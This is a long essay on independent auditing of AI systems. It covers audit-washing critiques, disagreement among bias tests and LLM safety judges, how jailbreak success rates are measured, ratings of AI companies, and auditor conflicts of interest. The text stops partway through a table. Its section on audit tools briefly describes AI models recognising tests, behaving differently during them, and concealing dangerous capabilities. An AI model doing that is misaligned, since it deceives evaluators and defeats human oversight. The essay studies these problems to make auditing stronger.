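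Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want similar supervision for the auditors of companies that build the most capable AI models. They don't think transparency is enough, because many details of a developer's safety and security measures are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. Someone therefore has to examine them in private. Outsiders are right to distrust developers that check themselves, and governments may lack the expertise, staff or speed to do all the checking. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors, for-profit and non-profit, should do the audits, with access to models, training processes, internal records and staff.

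The public would have to take these auditors' conclusions largely on trust, since it couldn't see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They would make auditors disclose financial relationships and standardise the terms of an audit so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would enforce the rules, using government-approved standards.

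They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

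Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Findings at any level should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, for example after a major model update.

Fathom also wants public authority over private assessors, but relies more on competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a marketplace of licensed, expert-led organisations that check whether AI systems meet agreed standards. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those whose systems passed would get a signal of trust and more certainty about their legal position. The company that builds a system, the organisation that tests it and the body that sets the standard would all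 be separate. Fathom presents this in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* as a "third way" for a public that doubts both government and industry.

Fathom's plan requires verifiers to examine the models directly, using their own tools and methods, because a process audit alone would not be enough. Fathom compares this examination to an independent crash test.

In a voluntary scheme with competing verifiers, developers may choose the least demanding verifier or not take part at all. Fathom's licensing requirement guards against lax verifiers if the licensing body is willing to withdraw licences, and the legal benefits are meant to persuade developers to take part.

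Supporters of public oversight also disagree about what should happen when a verifier finds a dangerous model, so even an excellent audit could have different effects under different proposals. Fathom compares several American proposals. One, GAAIA, would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block or deter a model's deployment if outside assessors find an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's plan goes least far and gives the government an advisory role.

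Others would give industry or government a larger role. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In Europe, the think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to fund a market of outside assessors. It also wants them to explore expanding governments' own ability to test models, so that officials don't depend entirely on private firms for technical advice.

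### Doubt that private audits protect the public

The oldest of these criticisms is that audits can make a company look responsible without changing what it does. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this "audit-washing" in 2022, by analogy with greenwashing. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued that audits should not become the main policy response to harm from algorithms, partly because they could strengthen the companies policymakers were trying to restrain.

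The earlier hiring example shows how an audit can protect a company from complaints. The software's impact ratio was 0.5 for engineering jobs but about 0.92 when the auditor pooled all the jobs. If a rejected engineer complained, the company could respond with an accurate, independent report that gave the ratio as 0.92. The applicant would have been better off with no audit and a regulator asking for the data.

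Sceptics are therefore wary of treating public confidence as the goal. *AI assessments enhancing confidence in AI*, by the accountancy firm EY, describes assessments as a way to build the confidence that AI needs to fulfil its potential. A sceptic would reply that confidence is only worth having if the system deserves it. Undeserved confidence is more dangerous when passing an audit brings legal protection. Armilla explains that one of the California bills proposed to exempt developers from liability if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. The Partnership on AI questioned whether such a blanket exemption would share the risk fairly between developers and the public, given the state of evaluation science.

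The alternatives usually involve someone the developer did not choose. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) calls on policymakers to support people seeking redress for harm from AI, for instance by filing briefs in important court cases. It also argues that Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, should not protect generative AI. A company that expects to lose in court has a reason to fix a defect even if no auditor has noticed it.

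Researchers who investigate AI systems without the developer's permission are another possible check. However, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it. The paper proposes a legal safe harbour for good-faith research.

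NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has suggested that a healthy practice of independent evaluation may depend partly on exposing auditors to liability, but Fathom warns that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the market. A liability law would have to punish auditors who never ran the tests without deterring those who ran them competently and missed something.

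The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, has set out many of the sceptics' concerns without rejecting audits. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It lists eight factors that must be in place before outside assessment can be effective. One of its examples of what can go wrong is New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

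A companion article, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), grants that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and contribute expertise that a company lacks, but warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult". It also raises concerns about AI companies capturing the scheme to serve their own interests, and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's point that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights and liberties. For example, an auditor could competently test whether a model helps people build weapons without testing whether it treats job applicants fairly.

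Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both articles and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix defects, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Bogen still called third-party evaluations "a critical piece of the puzzle". In the earlier *Assessing AI* (2025), Bogen advised assessors to match an assessment's scope to its purpose and to disclose their methods and the version they tested.

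Other sceptics focus on whether the evaluators are independent. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (October 2026), Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticises the rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test advanced models, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a man evaluates his sister's AI company while she is offering him a job at four times his salary. Gaps in the rules make it harder for outsiders to rule out that an evaluator has softened a finding, though they don't prove that any has.

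A more radical objection comes from people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an online forum, argues that developers should have to prove their work safe before they continue. It accuses evaluation organisations of reversing this burden by letting development continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. One commenter objected that evaluators' work had often helped to get regulations passed. Better auditors wouldn't answer the essay's objection, which is about what the law should permit when nobody knows whether a system is safe.

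### Where the views overlap

Supporters of all four views want to know more about what auditors do and whom they work for. Their clearest common ground is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and evaluators may not accept payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also want developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. Desai and the CDT authors could accept most of this, but Bak-Coleman thinks such rules still leave too many indirect ties.

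Insurance and regulation are also more compatible than the market view might suggest. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. It argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would make an insurance market possible. On this account, the government has to act first. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify insurance coverage for AI risks and to require audits when buying AI systems. They also propose an accreditation programme consistent with the views of Brown and Sullivan.

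Several groups would change who pays for audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that small assessors don't depend on the companies whose products they test. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the client pay the auditor.

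The four views differ mainly on what should happen to an auditor that passes a dangerous system. Under the market view, it loses customers or its clients' insurance premiums rise. A profession would take away its credentials, and a public overseer would take away its licence. Sceptics would let injured people sue and give regulators and researchers the means to find the fault without the auditor's help. A country could do all of these things, but money and political attention are limited, and protecting audited companies from lawsuits conflicts with relying on lawsuits.

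### Six questions that divide them

The choice between these views depends partly on facts and partly on values, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for faster progress.

1. **Do different AI audit tools disagree about the same system, and why?** If they disagree because they look at different things, buyers can read the scope or commission several audits, which suits the market view. If they measure the same thing differently, common standards have more to offer.

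2. **Does payment by the client change what auditors find?** Desai would manage the conflict with disclosure and quality review. That may be enough if the effect is small. A large effect would favour common funds or public money.

3. **Can outsiders compare audits once auditors publish their methods?** Buyers and insurers can't reward careful work if every report uses a different method. But a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare its system to pass, and Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this.

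4. **Do standards and accreditation make audits more rigorous?** Brown and Sullivan expect them to. The danger is box-ticking, in which an auditor meets every formal requirement without showing that the risk is under control.

5. **What happened when regulators in other industries relied on private assessors?** Desai cites decades of experience in financial reporting and cybersecurity as a reason for confidence in professional assurance. Bogen cites finance and aviation as warnings.

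6. **Does supervising auditors improve their work, and who is able to do it?** Brundage and colleagues need an overseer that understands the technology and is willing to revoke an auditor's accreditation. If the companies can capture that overseer as well, the case for liability and independent research becomes stronger.

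## Whether AI audit tools disagree as ESG ratings do

Like ESG ratings, AI audit tools can disagree because they differ in scope, measurement or weighting. Differences in measurement contributed most to the disagreement among ESG ratings. The most direct test of whether AI audits share the problem would be to have several commercial vendors audit the same system, but none of the main studies has done that. Researchers have instead compared published bias tests, automated judges of harmful answers, and ratings of AI companies. They have found a lot of disagreement, though some of it is less worrying than it looks.

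### One hiring system, two correct results

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a company's software selects 120 of the men and 50 of the women. One audit tool covers all the applicants, and another covers only the qualified ones.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 120 of 400 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Qualified applicants | 105 of 150 (70%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
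| Unqualified applicants | 15 of 250 (6%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

The tool that counts all applicants reports an impact ratio of 25/30, or 0.83, so the software passes the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool that counts only qualified applicants flags the software because it selects 70% of the qualified men and 48% of the qualified women.

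Both tools compute correctly. Half of the women are qualified but only 37.5% of the men, which raises the women's overall selection rate and hides the gap. Fixing the software could reverse the two results. If it selected women at the same rates as equally qualified men, it would choose 70 of the qualified women and 6 of the others, or 38% of all the women. The men's rate of 30% would be 0.79 times the women's, and the software would fail the four-fifths rule.

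Two tools that both look at qualified applicants can also disagree because they measure qualification differently. One might use exam results and another managers' ratings, which could be biased. The tools differ in scope if only one also tests for age discrimination. Weight matters once a vendor combines results into an overall grade. A system with 90 points for security and 40 for fairness would get 80 overall if security counted for four-fifths of the grade, and 50 if fairness did.

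As with ESG ratings, whether a disagreement counts as one of scope or of measurement depends on how broad the categories are. The two tools in the table differ in measurement if "gender fairness" is a single category, but in scope if the treatment of qualified applicants is a separate category. An auditor can even get both results from one product, because AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM, includes both kinds of measure (*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, 2025).

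### Where AI systems differ from companies

Measurement errors should be easier to find in AI audits than in ESG ratings, because an AI auditor can repeat a test under different conditions, which isn't possible with a company's past year. For example, an auditor can run the same 1,000 CVs through hiring software twice, change only the names, or give the whole file to another auditor to check.

Repeating a test only works if the system stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated safety judges, left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Two auditors who test a chatbot a month apart may be testing different models, so their results could conflict and both be right. Many chatbots also answer the same question differently each time, so auditors need to repeat each question and report how many times they asked it.

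An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model has no fixed test routine to detect, but an artificial question with numbered options looks quite unlike a customer's message. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, warn that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities.

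If a model detected that every tool's questions were a test, the tools would agree but misrepresent how the model behaves with customers. If it detected this for only some tools' questions, the tools would disagree even if their scope and scoring were identical. An auditor can look for this problem by making the same request in an obvious test and in a realistic conversation, and by keeping some questions secret. A difference between the results is a warning, though the model might only be sensitive to wording.

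### Bias tests that rank the same models differently

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a direct comparison of audit tools. It applies ten tests of gender bias to ten recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some tests ask direct questions about men and women. Others have the model write a description of a person, work out whom a pronoun refers to, or choose between two equally good job candidates. The study converts the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favours men or follows a stereotype.

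Eight of the ten tests detected bias, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.07 for the eight tests, below the average of about 0.12 that random rankings would produce. A buyer who saw only one test could have misjudged Mistral Large, which had by far the most stereotyped score on the pronoun test (0.83) and the most balanced score on the hiring test (0.00).

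The tests might have disagreed because the models were too similar to rank, or because the tests were measuring different things. The models certainly were similar. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and none could reliably rank the ten models. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers added six older or smaller models to widen the differences between models. Several tests then became more consistent with themselves. For example, the reliability of the test based on written descriptions rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But agreement between the tests stayed at chance level.

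The direction of the bias also suggests that the tests measure different things. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted pronouns, but they favoured women when the test forced them to choose a candidate. Similarly, models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 forced decisions, yet their written descriptions still leaned slightly towards stereotypes. An employer who uses a model to choose candidates needs a different test from one who uses it to write job adverts.

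The study covered too few models and tests to rule out weak agreement between the tests. On age bias the rankings did agree more than chance would predict (W = 0.32), but the agreement was no longer significant once the researchers left out tests on which most models gave neutral answers. They also rebuilt all ten tests instead of running the original software, and one test was their own, although removing it changed little. Guey and colleagues estimate that the hiring test would need about 38 questions instead of 12 to rank such similar models reliably, and that another test would need about 1,000 instead of 32. Adding questions would make each test more precise, but a hiring test and a pronoun test would still measure different things.

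Two well-known tests found almost no preference. On one of them, which asks models to compare groups directly, the typical model answered "equal" 98% of the time. Developers have probably trained models to answer such questions neutrally. A model can pass these familiar questions and still show a strong preference when it has to choose. The effect on an auditor is similar to that of a model recognising the test, although this result doesn't prove that models do so.

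Tools that use different formulas can also disagree about the same system tested on the same data. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several fairness measures to two face recognition models. The measures conflicted on which groups the models treated fairly, and still did when the researchers changed the threshold for declaring a match.

Comparisons of whole toolkits provide less evidence about whether results agree. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) compared fairness tools on criteria such as installation, documentation and updates. *seeBias* (2025) found that neither AI Fairness 360 nor Microsoft's Fairlearn directly implements calibration-based assessments, which check whether a predicted risk of, say, 30% means the same thing for every group. An auditor who uses only the measures built into those toolkits would miss a system that exaggerates the risk for one group.

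In 2023, the World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 governance tools published by governments and international bodies and found problematic methods in 38% of them. Among other things, it objected to using the four-fifths rule outside the American employment cases for which regulators wrote it. The invented hiring example shows that the rule can mislead even in employment. A later review by Kuehnert and colleagues found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). Neither review measured how often two tools disagree about the same system.

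### Automated judges of harmful answers

An auditor who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may collect thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Auditors therefore often use software, including other language models, to decide which answers are harmful. The share of attempts that produce a harmful answer is called the attack success rate.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight of these automated judges on identical answers. They attacked two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests each, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. By those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 more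 vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%).

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and in 918 of those cases they agreed that the attack had failed. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered harmful, so they disagreed on most of the answers an auditor would want to know about.

Some of the disagreement was about scope. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. Some was measurement error, such as the same tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful also had a large effect. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate it gave was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels used for reference came from one person, so they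 are not definitive.

Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six language models' judgments of the same chatbot answers. Krippendorff's alpha for whether answers about violence and similar topics were safe was 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.55 for ESG ratings. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, no better than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku, labelled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. It disagreed with the other judges about the standard rather than about what the answers contained.

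The six judges' verdicts on those answers still matched 74% of the time, but judges who label nearly everything safe will often match by chance. Two judges who each labelled 90% of answers safe at random would agree 82% of the time. A vendor could nonetheless advertise the 74% figure as strong agreement.

Automated judges can agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with human labels for 6,642 answers to attempted attacks, and found that they did only slightly better than chance. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. A majority vote will not correct errors that most judges share. However, the test was harder than ordinary use, because another automated judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise.

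Other researchers have found better results. In a test of only 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two automated judges agreed with three people at least as closely as the people agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.74 for final answers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) accepts that leading models often match people on standard tests, but says they may fail on unfamiliar cases. It also cites a finding that the best judges do better without instructions, and doubts whether judges follow their instructions. If they don't, a regulator's careful definition of harm may have little effect on the verdicts.

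These results are compatible. Automated judges are good enough to remove obvious refusals and find obvious violations. People should check a sample of a judge's verdicts on financial advice, or on answers to an unusual attack, before an auditor relies on it to evaluate that kind of answer.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Two vendors may report different attack success rates because one made more attempts at each request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published claim that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request and counted as a success if any of them worked, while the older attack had one scored attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

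The researchers also sent each harmful request 50 times, without any attack technique, to a model that an earlier study had rated among the safest. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the earlier study had a reported success rate of 88%, although the two studies used different judges. A success rate in an audit report is therefore very little use without the number of attempts.

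Errors by the judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an example based on figures from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give 100 answers, of which 50 are harmful. For the first system, the judge catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, giving a measured harm rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, giving 60%. The judge classifies 80 answers correctly in each case, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Vendors would need to report both kinds of error for each system they compare.

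The requests themselves may be poor tests. An earlier study included ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model could therefore score badly on that test by giving acceptable answers.

Success rates can be compared if the testers use the same kinds of request, count attempts in the same way, and know how often the judge errs on each system. These conditions are demanding, but they are more precise than anything ESG raters have agreed on, and a second auditor can check whether the first met them.

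### Ratings of AI companies

Published ratings of AI companies are the nearest equivalent to ESG ratings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, past incidents, whistleblowing and military use. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria and gave scores from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

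SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have mostly ranked companies in a similar order. In mid-2025, SaferAI ranked five large American developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute had ranked the same five in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The rankings match on eight of the ten possible pairs, and both mismatches involve Meta. Five companies are too few for a meaningful correlation, and some companies may have changed between the two ratings.

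A difference in scope could explain why the two ratings disagree about Meta. In the institute's 2026 index, Meta got a C− for its safety framework but a D− for current harms, which SaferAI doesn't rate. Where the ratings agree, the reason may partly be that they share a method. The institute assesses safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, and its 2025 scoring sheets use similar weighted criteria. Readers should not treat the two ratings as independent opinions.

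The scoring sheets also show that weights can change the order of companies with close scores, but rarely of those far apart. In Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Meta scored 33% and Anthropic 28%. In its *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic scored 48% and Meta 15%. If these were the only two categories, Meta would rank above Anthropic only if risk identification counted for more than 87% of the total. Google DeepMind scored 17% on identification and 16% on governance, while xAI scored 5% and 23%, so xAI would rank higher if governance counted for more than about 63%.

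The same document can also get scores that look very different on two scales. The institute gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, and SaferAI gave it 34%. The institute assessed the company later, but a reader who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge how far the two organisations disagree.

Outsiders can't tell how much the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers disagree. Seven experts grade the companies, and each decides how much weight to give the evidence. The institute publishes the average but keeps the individual grades confidential. Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so a slightly different grade from one reviewer in a couple of categories could have reversed their order. The institute could publish the spread of the grades without naming the reviewers.

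### Whether two human assessors would agree

Many audits depend on an assessor's reading of documents and interviews rather than on a test score. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, have designed a framework to make these audits more consistent. The assessor interviews the people who commissioned, built and use a system, and collects its data, code and documents. A rubric covers each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. For each topic, the assessor rates the process and the outcome separately as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".

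The ratings lead to one of four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge the system, so a client can't withhold documents and still receive a clean report. The other three are for systems that fall short of basic expectations, meet them, or follow the best current practice.

The researchers applied the framework to a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people about the two systems and found problems that a test of the software could easily have missed. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen to be doing something with AI, and one designer said it was "building something that no one was asking for". The company had withdrawn the tool before the assessment.

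The researchers then interviewed six experts, who had seen a 10-minute presentation of the framework but had not used it. They mostly thought it was thorough and usable. The pilots also didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from the two systems, so they tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test of effectiveness would take years.

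The study didn't measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different assessors agree when given the same case and evidence. Two of the researchers compared how they had sorted the themes in three interview transcripts and largely agreed, but this doesn't show whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade. Three of the six experts thought that errors could arise from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or missing information. The rubric is worded loosely enough to allow inconsistent judgements. On how well a team has considered existing ways of working, for example, "intermediate" differs from "industry-leading" mainly in having "some room for improvement".

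Filling this gap would take fairly few resources. The researchers could give the same interview transcripts and documents to ten trained assessors and compare their ratings topic by topic. If the assessors disagreed mostly on a few topics, the researchers could rewrite those parts of the rubric and repeat the test. Until someone does this, a company with an "intermediate" rating can't know whether another assessor would have rated it "basic".

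### Testing the auditors

Agreement between auditors is useful, but they may all miss the same fault. One solution is a reference system with planted faults. An organiser could make 20 copies of a piece of hiring software and change ten to lower the score of any CV that mentions a career break. Auditors would receive the copies without knowing which were faulty. The organiser would then count the faults each auditor found and the false alarms each raised. The ten clean copies are as important as the faulty ones because an auditor could find every fault by flagging all 20.

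A test with ten faulty copies would easily distinguish an auditor who finds nine faults in ten from one who finds three in ten. Smaller differences need a larger test, because an auditor who finds seven in ten on average would still find at least nine of the ten about 15% of the time. Planted faults may also be simpler than real ones, and vendors could prepare for them once they knew what to expect. The organiser would have to keep inventing new faults, and would ideally send the software through an ordinary client so that the auditor didn't recognise the test.

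In a blind repeat audit, two auditors receive the same version of a real system, the same records and the same question, and neither knows about the other. Having one auditor repeat the job without knowing it is a repeat also helps, because it shows how much that auditor's own results vary. If they vary by three percentage points, a three-point gap between two auditors is no cause for concern. A blind repeat can reveal disagreement on realistic cases, but it can't show which auditor is right.

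Proficiency tests extend the idea to many providers. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water already take them. An organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample and compares its result with a reference value. The usual score, z, is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by the spread expected among competent laboratories. A z above 3 or below -3 normally counts as a failure.

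In the invented hiring example, the true gap between qualified men and women is 22 percentage points. If competent auditors should typically be within about 2 points of that, an auditor who reported a gap of 14 points would have a z of −4 and would fail. The organiser shouldn't use the auditors' average result as the reference value, because automated judges can share the same errors. AI software has an advantage over blood because every provider can receive an identical copy. For a large model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer would have to keep one version unchanged until every provider had finished.

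A proficiency test could also show whether AI audit tools disagree as ESG ratings do. Suppose 20 providers assess the same 15 systems, some good and some very bad, in two rounds. In one round, each provider chooses its own scope and method. In the other, the organiser specifies the groups to compare, the records to use, the definition of a qualified applicant and the pass mark. If most of the disagreement disappears under the fixed rules, the providers had been answering different questions, a problem buyers can manage themselves.

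The ESG problem would have recurred if providers given the same question and the same records still ranked the systems very differently, and if the differences between providers were much larger than those between each provider's own repeat audits. A Krippendorff's alpha below the usual minimum of 0.667 in the round with fixed rules would be a reasonable warning sign. Signs of a rater effect, in which a provider's view of a system's fairness, for example, influences its security score, would be further evidence. The organiser should include very different systems, because even good tests may fail to rank near-identical ones, and should plant faults in some of them to detect cases where all 20 providers agree but are wrong.

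## Whether payment by the client bends the result

A proficiency test can show whether an auditor can find a fault, but not whether the auditor will report it to a client who pays the bill and could hire someone else next year. Most commercial AI auditors work for such clients. The best evidence on how payment by the client affects their reports comes from other markets, above all a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

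### How a client can get a kinder audit

A client can get a favourable report from an honest auditor by shopping around. Suppose three competent firms each take a preliminary look at a developer's hiring software and estimate its impact ratio at 0.75, 0.78 and 0.82. Only the last figure passes the four-fifths rule. If the developer hires the firm that found 0.82, customers will see one honest report with a pass and never hear about the other two estimates. A client can gain more this way when audit tools disagree more widely.

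The client can also narrow the question. An auditor who would refuse to change a number may still agree to analyze all of a product's jobs together, which hid the gap among engineers in the earlier example. If the auditor objects, the client may find another firm that accepts its scope.

Many audit firms also sell advice. A firm that earns £50,000 from an audit and £300,000 from helping the same client write its AI policies could lose seven times the audit fee if it quarrels with that client. It may also end up auditing its own advice.

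Evaluators of the most advanced models also have to worry about losing access. A developer can stop sharing unreleased models with a group that embarrassed it. Even a non-profit that takes no fee is under this pressure, because it can't do its work without the models.

### When leniency pays

An auditor who thinks only about money will be lenient when:

chance of losing the client × the client's future fees > chance of detection × penalty

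If an honest adverse report brings a 40% chance of losing a client who would otherwise pay £500,000 over the next few years, it costs the auditor £200,000 on average. With a £2 million penalty for a false report, the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter the auditor. This threshold varies greatly with the client's value, the chance of losing the client and the size of the penalty.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
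|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The client would also buy £1 million of advice | 30% |
| Skipping most of the tests saves the auditor £100,000 | 15% |
| The auditor is a small firm with only £300,000 to lose | 67% |
| Another firm must take over soon, so only £100,000 of future fees is at stake | 2% |

Even a 10% chance of catching a lenient auditor can be hard to reach, because the fault must do visible harm and someone must trace it back to the audit. If the chances of these two steps are 30% and 25%, the overall chance is only 7.5%. Updates to the model make the tracing harder.

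The penalty includes the fees lost when other clients leave after a scandal, so a large, well-known firm usually has more to lose than a new one. This favours the accountancy firms over the small specialists in the AI audit market. But having more to lose isn't a complete protection, since Enron's auditor was one of the largest accountancy firms in the world.

The condition also assumes that auditors weigh fees against fines. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they mean to be. Such an auditor would read each doubtful result in the client's favour without thinking about the money, so a larger fine might not help much.

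Not every client wants a lenient audit. A hospital that commissions an audit of its triage software before using it on patients has good reason to want the truth, and more reason than a developer that needs a certificate to close a sale.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm. The firm measures air and water pollution on three visits during the year, then reports to the plant and the state regulator.

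Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements, even though the rules look strict. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years and can strike off firms that file false reports, and no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

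Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in collaboration with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
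- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- **Back-checks:** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

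The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

Where plants hired their own auditors, the reported readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59% of readings over it.

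| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
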